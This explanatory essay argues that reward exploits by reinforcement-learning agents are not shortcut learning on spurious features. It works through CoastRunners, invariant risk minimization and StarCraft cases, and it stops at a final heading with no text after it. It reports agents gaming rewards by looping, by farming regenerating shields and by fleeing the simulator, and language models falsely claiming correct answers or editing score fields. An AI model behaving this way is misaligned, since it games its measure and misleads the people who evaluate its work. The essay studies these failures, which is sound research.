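# Why reward exploits by AI agents are not spurious input features

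## Shortcuts in classifiers and exploits by agents

In machine learning, designers pick a measure of success, and a training procedure uses data or experience to adjust a program until it does well on that measure. Sometimes the program does very well on the measure but still fails at the job the designers had in mind. In one stock example, an image classifier labels animals as cows because they stand on grass, and so misses a cow on a beach. In another, a game-playing program steers a racing boat in circles to collect points and never finishes the race. Researchers call the classifier's rule a shortcut, and the boat's behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming.

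Writers often treat the boat example as another version of the cow example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), a widely used survey of the classifier problem, lists reward hacking among its examples of shortcuts. Judging that comparison takes some knowledge of how classifiers and agents learn.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, designers collect a dataset of inputs, such as photographs, and label each one with the output they want the program to produce. The dataset stays the same throughout training. The training procedure goes through the examples many times, compares the program's output with the label, and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make errors rarer. Designers usually check the result by measuring the error on a random part of the same dataset that they held back from training.

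A random split of this kind can reveal that a program has only memorised its examples, but not that it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer throughout the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy case, in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features therefore separated the two classes perfectly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes around. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

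The best-known version of the cow example is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A network is trained to classify photographs of cows and camels. Because of where people tend to meet these animals, most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network reaches a low error but then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it held in the past, and they also define this idea mathematically. The background in these photographs is a *spurious feature*, an input variable that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies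 on a spurious feature.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs through a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". The paper uses a handful of such pictures as illustrations, and its main experiment is more careful. It used pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new locations. The error was 19 percent at the familiar locations and 41 percent at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a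 box around the animal cut both errors by more than half, but the error was still about 20 percent at new locations, against 8 percent at familiar ones. The wider scenery therefore can't fully explain the gap. Lighting and camera type also differ from place to place, and a box around a coyote still includes some ground.

Larger and newer models still rely on shortcuts. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that also accept images. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96 percent of the time in street scenes and 83 percent of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. *CueClash* (2026) asked the most capable current models, run at low reasoning effort, about three-dimensional relations in pictures. They answered 76 to 86 percent correctly, but their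 answers tended to follow the flat layout of the picture, with a shortcut gap of 18 to 37 points. The gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the same models received the scene as a top-down map with coordinates.

Not every classifier error comes from a shortcut, though. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes against twenty kinds of background. The accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, dropped by about 24 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. But they found that only about 9 percent of CLIP's mistakes on unedited photographs came from attention to the background. Far more came from confusing lookalikes, such as one ape with another.

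### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning does not use labels. An *agent* is a program that acts step by step in an *environment*, which may be a game, a simulator or a piece of software, with all its rules and bugs. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward in total. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising cases from across the field, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Nobody shows the robot the right movement for each moment, so it has to find one by trial and error.

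The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, which in a boat game would include where the boat is and which targets are standing. The agent takes an action *a*, and the *dynamics* *T* give the probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state is *s*′. The reward function *R* gives a number *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking that action in that state. The agent's *policy* π is its rule for choosing actions, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*.

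One run through the environment yields a series of rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. Their sum is the *return*,

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since chance usually plays a part, what matters about a policy is its expected return *J*(π), the average over many runs. Training is a search for policies with a high *J*.

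There is a second way to write the same quantity, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use throughout their analysis. Let *F*π(*s*, *a*) be the number of times that policy π can expect to be in state *s* and take action *a*, with later visits discounted as before. Then

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) · *F*π(*s*, *a*),

with the sum running over all states and actions. In words: multiply what each step pays by how often the policy takes it, and add up. Dividing the visit counts by their total gives the *visitation distribution*, which records how the policy's time is spread over states and actions. A boat that runs the race spreads its visits along the whole course, while a boat that circles piles them up in one spot. The visit counts depend on the policy and on the dynamics together, because an agent can only go where the environment lets its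 actions take it.

People write or borrow the reward function, and it rarely captures everything they want. The *proxy reward* is the score on which the agent trains, and the *intended outcome* is what the designers wanted that score to stand for. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but which earns a point only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable when there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order.

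Researchers often can't reward only the intended outcome, because it happens too rarely for an agent to learn from. Dharna and colleagues describe the dungeon game NetHack, where winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carrying it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent practically never wins, so a reward for winning alone would teach it nothing. Researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

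Those agents had found an *exploit*: a strategy that earns high proxy reward without bringing about the intended outcome. Learning an exploit is called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the behaviour as one that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

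### The boat that never finished

The most famous exploit comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is the original account. OpenAI was training agents on a range of games through Universe, its software for training and measuring them. (Dharna and colleagues list CoastRunners with the Atari games, which does not fit OpenAI's account.) Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

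OpenAI's researchers included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The assumption was reasonable, because a person trying to win passes the targets along the way and knows without being told that they are secondary.

The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets that reappeared after a while. It timed its laps to hit each one just as it came back. The boat kept catching fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, its score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

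In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech given almost nine years later, Clark (2025) recalled Amodei's reaction to finding the behaviour: "I love this boat! It explains the safety problem." Clark described a single high-score barrel in the middle of the course, whereas the original post describes three targets in a lagoon, so the post is the better source for details. Clark also said he saw no difference between the boat and a present-day language model trained on some confusing reward that correlates with being helpful.

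Later writers have asked what was wrong with the reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way to a goal, and observe that such rewards can change which policy is best. Dharna and colleagues focus on the track. They argue that rewarding an agent for items along a path seems a reasonable way to get it to follow the path, but if the items come back, the agent can get stuck collecting them. If the targets had been in slightly different places, or there had been no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. They conclude that one cannot analyse the reward function without the environment in which the agent earns the reward. Krakovna and colleagues had already counted the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification.

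In a recent test, a language model also got stuck in a loop in a boat-race game, but its behavior looks more like poor play than like the CoastRunners agent's high-reward strategy. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models a text version of a small boat-race game in which an agent earns reward on arrow tiles around a circuit. GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and collected more of the visible reward, 24 points against GPT-5-mini's 9. Neither model had trained on the game or knew its rules.

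### Why the two look alike

The classifier and the boat both performed well on the measure used to judge them without doing what their designers wanted, which was to recognise cows and to finish races. A network that relies on the landscape makes few errors on its training photographs, and few on any random sample held back from them. The boat scored higher than human players. A designer who looked only at the error rate or the score would have been pleased with both.

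In both cases, the designers also relied on things that usually go together. Cows are mostly on grass, and a person racing a boat mostly earns points by progressing through the race. The classifier learned to use the grass, and the agent learned to collect the points. People were surprised to discover this from a photograph of a cow by the sea that the classifier got wrong, and from a recording of a burning boat going in circles. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcut learning partly by this kind of surprise, a mismatch between the strategy people intended and the one the system learned. They give a similar example from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm set to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost. They write of reward functions that contain "unexpected shortcuts", and Krakovna and colleagues likewise speak of an agent finding a shortcut to reward.

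Using the word "shortcut" for both failures matters in practice. Researchers have spent years developing ways to detect shortcuts in classifiers and train them away, and those methods ought to carry over to agents if the boat's circling is a shortcut in the same sense. Are the cow and the boat the same kind of failure, or do they only look alike?

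## The argument that an exploit is a spurious correlation

The cow classifier and the boat agent can be seen as failing in the same way, because training responds only to a measure. If an unintended rule does as well on that measure as the intended one, or better, training does not push the learner towards the intended rule. A classifier can lower its error by detecting cows or by detecting grass, and an agent can raise its score by racing or by circling. On this view, reward hacking is shortcut learning with a reward as the training signal.

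### Who makes the comparison

The comparison has been in print since at least April 2020, when Geirhos and colleagues released their survey and Krakovna and colleagues published their post on specification gaming. Both use the example of a student, who learns history by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam in the survey, and copies his homework from someone else in the post. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Experimenters commonly train animals with rewards, so the story suggests that a learner working for reward can pick up the wrong cue just as a classifier can.

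However, the survey's claims about agents are looser than its own definition of shortcuts. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on new data from the training source but fail on data from elsewhere. For agents, it locates the shortcuts in reward functions, which are not decision rules, and its Tetris example involves no test on changed data. Its other example from reinforcement learning fits the definition better. Robots that learn in a simulator often do badly in the real world, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to narrow adaptation to details of the simulation. Varying the colours, sizes, textures and lighting in the simulator helps a lot.

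Lilian Weng's essay *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls shortcut learning in classification "a concept closely related to reward hacking", but does not equate the two. Her example of shortcut learning is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. She defines reward hacking separately, as exploiting flaws or ambiguities in the reward function.

Weng also discusses *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end still ran there when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made this rarer. The agent closely resembles the cow classifier because it could have learned to seek either the coin or the right-hand end, and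 training did little to favor the coin.

Later papers linked reward hacking more closely to spurious correlation. Deng and Yang (2024) quoted Weng's sentence and coined the term "data-induced reward hacking" for cases in which a model learns to write longer answers because length correlated with human approval in its training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to spurious correlations in the learned judge, a model trained on human preferences to score an agent's output. Such a judge may give higher scores to long or flattering answers, and a language model trained against it then exploits these shortcuts. *DynaCF* (2026) describes the same two steps, in which the judge learns shortcuts and further training can amplify them into reward hacking. In both 2026 papers, the judge takes the shortcut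 and a different model exploits it, so using one name for both would obscure the fact that they are separate steps.

The broadest version of the argument comes from IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026), a report on experiments by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, who built four games with deliberate loopholes for language models. In one, the models learned to refuse harmful requests in one style of writing and comply in another. In the other three, they could claim that their answers were correct when audits were rare, write summaries that merely shared many words with a reference text, or change a score field in the file they submitted. IBM Research attributes this behaviour to "a broader phenomenon known as shortcut learning" and recommends balanced data, no hidden correlations and evaluation under diverse conditions. However, only the game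 about writing style has an obvious counterpart to the grass. IBM Research also says that exploits can arise when the reward function is correct, which is hard to reconcile with the summary game, where the reward was word overlap.

There is a better argument for the comparison elsewhere in Weng's essay, in her discussion of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the causal variant of the law, a proxy and a goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy may do nothing for the goal. The boat fits this description. Among human players, score correlates with progress, but collecting points in some other way doesn't bring a boat closer to the finish. The correlation between score and success is then spurious in much the same sense as the one between grass and cows. But OpenAI's researchers relied on this correlation,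 and whether the agent relied on anything spurious is a separate question.

### Relations that stay the same

Someone who calls a correlation spurious predicts that it will not hold in other data. Several datasets from different sources give a better basis for that prediction than a single dataset, which gives little. Researchers usually call each source an "environment", but *setting* is used here to avoid confusion with the world an agent acts in. A relation that is the same in every setting is *invariant*.

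Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. Suppose that we want to predict a target *Y* from a list of variables *X*, and that we have data from several settings *e*. The method assumes that some subset *S* of the variables satisfies

*Y*ᵉ = μ + *X*ᵉγ + εᵉ

in every setting. Here μ is a constant, γ is a list of weights that are zero for every variable outside *S*, and εᵉ is random noise. The variables may be distributed quite differently from one setting to the next. The weights and the distribution of the noise must stay the same, and the noise must be independent of the variables in *S*. Put more simply, once we know the variables in *S*, the setting tells us nothing more about *Y*.

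The direct causes of *Y* have this property if whatever distinguishes the settings does not act on *Y* itself and there is no feedback loop through *Y*. Peters and colleagues therefore test every subset of variables for invariance and keep only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5 percent of the time, then with at least 95 percent probability the result contains no variable from outside *S*. This is because the true subset, *S*, passes with at least that probability, and when it does, any variable common to all the passing subsets must belong to it.

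One example comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so its distribution was not invariant. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, which makes YPL273W a candidate cause. With data from only one setting, the method can't identify any causes, because even the empty subset passes the invariance test.

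This does not carry over easily to photographs. A pixel is not a cause of anything one would want to predict, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to get around both problems. It learns the features and checks their invariance at the same time:

minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

on condition that, in every training setting *e*, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than *w*.

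Φ is the *representation*, a function that turns a raw input into features. The classifier *w* turns those features into a prediction, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then *w*. *R*ᵉ is the average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, in setting *e*, and the sum runs over the training settings. Without the condition, this would be empirical risk minimization, which is ordinary training on all the data together. The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible in each setting separately. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average label for a given value of the features must be the same in every setting.

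A search inside a search is expensive, so Arjovsky and colleagues used a simpler version in practice. It lets Φ produce the prediction directly, fixes *w* at the number 1, and minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇*R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ)‖² ],

where ∇ is the slope of the loss as *w* moves away from 1, and λ sets how heavily a slope counts. A slope other than zero means that the predictions in that setting would improve if they were all somewhat bolder or somewhat more timid. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time in one setting and 80 percent in another calls for different degrees of boldness, and so incurs a penalty.

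### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape gave the right label only 75 percent of the time. They then coloured each picture red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80 percent of the pictures in one training setting, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent at test.

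The percentages below follow from those numbers by arithmetic. The pooled column assumes two training settings of equal size.

| | Training, colour 80% | Training, colour 90% | Pooled training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape gives the right label | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour gives the right label | 80 | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Colour is right when shape and colour disagree | 57 | 75 | 65 | 4 |

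In the pooled data, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21 percent, of the pictures. The reverse happens in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11 percent. A learner that wants the fewest errors on the pooled data should therefore ignore shape and name the colour, which gives 85 percent accuracy in training and 10 percent at test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent at test, presumably because it memorised some training pictures and did not follow colour perfectly.

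Invariance leads to a different rule, which is to use shape alone. Colour's accuracy changes between the two training settings. Combining colour with shape doesn't remove the problem, because when the two disagree, colour is right 57 percent of the time in the first setting and 75 percent in the second. No single classifier that uses colour can therefore be the best in both. Shape is right 75 percent of the time in each. A representation that keeps nothing is also invariant, but it allows only guessing, at 50 percent, so shape has the lowest error among the invariant rules. The network trained with the practical version of IRM scored 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent at test, not far below a network that saw the pictures in grey (73.5 and 73.0).

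This example is closer to the boat than the cow is. The shortcut scores ten points higher than the intended rule in training, just as circling scored higher than racing. An advocate of the comparison can therefore cite a case where the learner did exactly what the measure rewarded, everyone still calls the result a spurious correlation, and a known method removes most of the problem.

### How well the method works

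The method is less dependable than the results on the digits suggest. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and worked out the exact solutions. With the original numbers, the practical version of IRM found the right rule. They then made shape right 90 percent of the time, and colour right 80 percent of the time in one training setting, 75 percent in the other and, as before, 10 percent at test. The squared loss at test was 0.18 for the full version of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version, which relied on colour more than ordinary training did. Adding more settings like these would not have helped, because the penalty measures only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, and some rules that use colour satisfy it. Kamath and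 colleagues also noted that Arjovsky and colleagues had used test results to tune the practical version, which nobody can do when the test setting is unknown.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, when the features combine linearly, the method succeeds if there are more training settings than dimensions along which the unstable features vary. Otherwise, a rule that uses only unstable features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant rule. Pictures have many such dimensions, and datasets rarely come from more than a few sources. For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can satisfy the practical objective almost perfectly and match the invariant rule on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained predictor in settings sufficiently unlike those in training. They also avoid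 the word "spurious" because the label may cause the unstable features in their model, and a correlation that arises because one variable causes the other is not strictly spurious, even if it is unreliable.

Recent evidence is more favourable to IRM, at least when researchers build the settings themselves. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on book reviews, news articles and film plots, and created shortcuts in three ways. In the simplest, they inserted a token that agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in one training setting, 90 percent in the other and never at test. IRM beat ordinary training at test by between 6.9 and 58.1 points in all nine combinations of dataset and type of shortcut, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data. They froze the language model and trained only a single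 linear layer on top of it, so the comparison is clean but the case is an easy one. In the earlier work they review, IRM had no consistent advantage on a large benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. It did better when researchers set up the training sources to differ in a bias they already knew about.

### Four premises

Arjovsky and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of extending all this to agents. Their paper ends with a conversation between two imaginary students, one of whom suggests treating episodes of reinforcement learning as different settings, in order to learn "the invariant part of behaviour leading to reward". Others have since developed invariance methods for agents. To carry the diagnosis and the remedies over from shortcuts to exploits, however, one needs four premises, which the cow and the digits satisfy so easily that they seldom get a mention:

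1. The learner goes wrong by relying on an input variable.
2. The training target is right on the training data.
3. The data do not depend on the learner.
4. The intended relation is stable across settings, and the shortcut is not.

If the fault lies in an input variable, one can correct it by removing that variable, which is called *masking*. This works well for the grey digits, because a network that cannot see colour cannot use it. Some agents do have this kind of fault. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language models that learn by reinforcement when to call a tool such as a search engine. Some of them learned to choose the tool from a superficial cue in the prompt. The effect was clear when the cue matched the type of task in at least 80 percent of the training examples, and almost absent at 70 percent or below. Deleting the cue from the prompt would stop such an agent from relying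 on it. To apply masking to exploits in general, one would have to identify a variable to remove in each case, such as one that the boat should not have seen.

If the target is right, people can also make new training examples without asking anyone for new answers. Someone who pastes a cow onto a beach knows that the label is still "cow", and adding such pictures weakens the link with grass. This method, called *augmentation*, depends entirely on the label being right. Some noise is acceptable. A quarter of the digit labels are wrong, but the average label for a given shape still favours the correct answer, and does so equally in every setting. The method fails if the target favours the wrong answer. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases with a flawed reward signal and cases in which the reward is reasonable but the environment has glitches or gaps, though they add that the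 line is fuzzy. Where the reward signal is flawed, each additional example has the same flaw.

Because the data don't depend on the learner, designers can control what the learner sees. They can collect photographs from more countries, or fix the share of matching colours at 80 and 90 percent, and those shares stay the same however the network changes during training. They can also compare two rules on the same examples. Training in *varied settings* relies on this independence, and so does the arithmetic in the table, which treats the pooled data as given before any rule is chosen. Peters and colleagues make a related but stricter assumption when they rule out feedback loops through the target. An agent's visitation distribution, by contrast, depends on its policy.

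The argument depends most on the premise about stability, because it connects "invariant" with "intended". This premise justifies *testing under shift*, in which a rule that relies on the shortcut should fail when conditions change, while the intended rule holds up. It also lets a method such as IRM find the intended rule without anyone naming the shortcut. But the mathematics does not refer to what people intended. If colour had matched the label in 85 percent of the pictures in both training settings, it would have passed the test of invariance along with shape. The rule with the lowest error would then have followed colour, with 10 percent accuracy at test as before. If shape had matched the label 70 percent of the time in one setting and 80 percent in the other, with colour steady at 85, IRM would have rejected shape and kept colour.

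## Where an exploit is located

If exploits were shortcuts, each one would involve something that the agent observes and ought to ignore, like the grass. One way to check is to define an exploit precisely and see whether the definition refers to the agent's observations.

### A definition without observations

Take two reward functions. *R*₁ is the proxy reward. *R*₂ scores what the designers actually wanted, and usually nobody has written it down. Every policy π then has two expected returns, *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π). Let π′ be a policy that the designers would have accepted, such as driving the race properly. The policy π is an exploit if

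*J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) < *J*₂(π′).

Both returns depend on the visit counts, which depend on the policy and the dynamics. Whether a behaviour is an exploit therefore depends on the policy, the proxy reward, the dynamics and the intended outcome. A change to any of these can turn an exploit into ordinary good play. For example, a boat that circles is not exploiting its reward if the designers wanted it to circle.

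The definition does not include what the agent observes. Neither does the definition of hackable reward functions by Skalse and colleagues, which requires the same pair of inequalities to hold for two policies in some set Π. Whether two reward functions are hackable therefore depends on Π and on the environment, which here consists of the states, actions, dynamics, starting-state probabilities and discount factor. A policy in this model chooses its actions from the true state, so the agent never mistakes one state for another, but reward hacking is still possible.

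Real agents often see only part of the state, through a camera or a list of readings. This limits the set of policies they can follow, Π, so observations indirectly affect which exploits are possible. Hiding a variable can remove an exploit if the agent needs that variable to carry it out. Hiding the grass, by contrast, helps a classifier because the grass is misleading evidence about the label.

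### Two ways to drive a race

A toy boat race with a time limit illustrates the definition. The boat earns one point for each target it hits. If it follows the course, it hits 8 targets and finishes. It can instead loop around three targets that keep reappearing and hit each one ten times before time runs out. The designers care only about finishing, which they value at 1.

| Policy | Proxy reward | Intended value |
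|---|---|---|
| Follow the course | 8 | 1 |
| Loop | 30 | 0 |

Looping earns more proxy reward than racing, but the designers prefer racing, so looping is an exploit. Training that finds the policy with the highest proxy reward will find looping or something that scores even higher.

A natural repair is to add 50 points for finishing. Following the course then earns 58 points, looping earns 30, and sitting still at the starting line earns nothing. The proxy's ranking of these three policies no longer contradicts the designers' ranking. The proxy places looping above sitting still, but the designers value both at 0.

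However, agents can also act at random. Suppose a boat follows the course one time in ten and otherwise sits still. It earns 5.8 points on average, and its intended value is 0.1. The proxy scores looping higher, at 30 points, but the designers prefer the boat that sometimes finishes. The two reward functions are therefore hackable again, even with the bonus.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

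Skalse and colleagues studied the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. They proved that two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy has the same expected return, or the two rank all policies identically. The result holds for any dynamics, as long as there are finitely many states and actions.

The proof is short for agents that can pick a plan at the start and remember it. Suppose that two non-trivial reward functions, a proxy and the true reward, are not hackable. Take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both. An agent can mix them by following the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy scores the same as one such mixture under the proxy and the same as one under the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture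 with a probability halfway between theirs beats the policy under one function and loses to it under the other, which would make the functions hackable. For every policy, the two mixtures must therefore be the same, so the two functions rank all policies in the same way.

For agents without such a memory, the proof relies on expected return being linear in the visit counts. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function puts a fixed weight on each coordinate, so policies with equal return lie along straight, parallel lines (or flat surfaces, when there are many coordinates). Two reward functions that rank policies differently have lines at different angles. If a point has other policies on all sides, moving from it in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that any policy that gives every action a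 nonzero probability is surrounded by other policies in this way.

Limiting the analysis to good policies doesn't help. They proved the same result for the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the best, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. In the race with the bonus, a boat that always finishes but misses one target earns 57 points. A boat that hits all 8 targets but sits still one time in a hundred earns 57.42, so it scores higher on the proxy although it finishes less often. But for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is not hackable and yet doesn't distinguish between exactly the same policies as the true reward. The set of all deterministic policies is finite in their model.

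The boat that misses one start in a hundred also shows how strict this definition is, since nobody would worry about such a boat. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even if it would never arise in training, as with an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. An agent also won't necessarily hack a hackable proxy. In the toy race with the 50-point bonus, the best policy is to follow the course. But these results bear directly on the premise about inputs, because the proxy and the true reward conflict even for agents whose observations are complete and correct.

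### What the boat needs to see

Suppose that, in the race without the bonus, the agent receives only exact readings of the boat's position and heading, which targets are standing, and how much time is left. The agent will still loop, because looping earns 30 and racing properly earns 8. None of these readings is a spurious feature like the grass, since an agent that raced properly would use them too.

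If the boat always starts in the same place and nothing in the game happens by chance, an agent can repeat the loop while observing only the time. It plays back a fixed list of steering commands and hits 30 targets. The exploit still works because the boat's actions lead to the rewarded states whether or not the agent observes them. By contrast, a cow classifier that loses its whole input can only give every photograph the same answer, so it loses its shortcut along with everything else it has learned.

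There is good evidence that agents can learn successful strategies in this blind way. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, studied the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side. They point out that when the starting state and the dynamics are not random, some best team policy depends only on the time step and which unit each agent controls. They then trained agents that observed only those two things. These blind agents won as often as agents with full observations in at least four of the battles, and failed to learn a good policy in only four. However, they did significantly worse overall, and the training algorithm could see the full state of the game. The blind agents were also winning battles as intended, so the experiment shows that a complex strategy may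 need no observations, but it doesn't show that blind agents discover exploits.

Randomness makes it harder for an agent to play blind. When Ellis and colleagues randomised the starting positions and unit types, fixed sequences of actions stopped working. Choppy water would likewise push a blind boat out of its loop, but also off the course. Masking the boat's observations would then make it worse at everything, without making it favour racing.

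### Two exploits in StarCraft

Two real exploits occurred in the same battles. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, in which agents aim to win as many battles as possible. The default reward guides them by giving points for damaging enemy units, more for killing them, and a bonus for victory. A simpler option gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

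Some units in the game have shields, which absorb damage before the unit loses health and regenerate if nobody attacks for a while. In an account written for Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan says the agents learned to repeatedly let enemy units recover their shields and then damage them again, when they could have killed them. The effect is visible in the score. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that the reward is scaled so that the total for a battle should be between 0 and 20, but agents can earn more than 20 because health and shields regenerate.

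The exploit arises because the agents are rewarded for damage and the game lets enemies recover, so damage can accumulate without bringing either side closer to winning. The agents observe the shields of enemies within sight, along with their health, type and position. These observations are accurate, and a good player would use them to choose whom to attack. Hiding them would make the agents worse at fighting and wouldn't reliably stop the exploit, since an agent could wait a fixed number of steps between attacks.

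Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, described an exploit from the first experiments, before the researchers added rewards for intermediate steps. Rewards were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". This handed the agents' units to StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was quite competent and fought the battles for them.

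The researchers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore list the case under weaknesses of the environment. They add that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents whenever the built-in player took over, the same behaviour would count as hacking the reward function. Both patches change the same expected return. The penalty changes what the agent earns outside the boundary, and the new boundary changes what happens to an agent that goes there. Whichever patch is chosen, the policy, reward, dynamics and intended outcome before it are the same. We therefore can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the fault was in the reward or in the environment.

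The toy race has the same ambiguity. The designers could reward each target only once, which changes the reward, or stop the targets from reappearing, which changes the dynamics. In both cases looping earns 3 points and racing earns 8. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar choice in a game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, where the hiding team learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers fenced in the playing area and penalized going far outside it. Dharna and colleagues say they could easily have put the case in either category.

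Whether someone repairs the cow classifier by cropping out the background or by adding photographs of cows on beaches, the diagnosis is the same: the grass was the misleading variable. An exploit has no such variable because it is a mismatch between several parts that may each look reasonable, so designers can often choose which part to patch.

The field-of-control case is also relevant to the premise that the training target is right. The researchers wanted agents that could control their own units, and a reward for winning was the right target for every battle they had in mind. It was wrong for the kind of battle the agents found, because a victory by the built-in player earned the full reward but was useless to the researchers.

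### A closer relative, the wrong target

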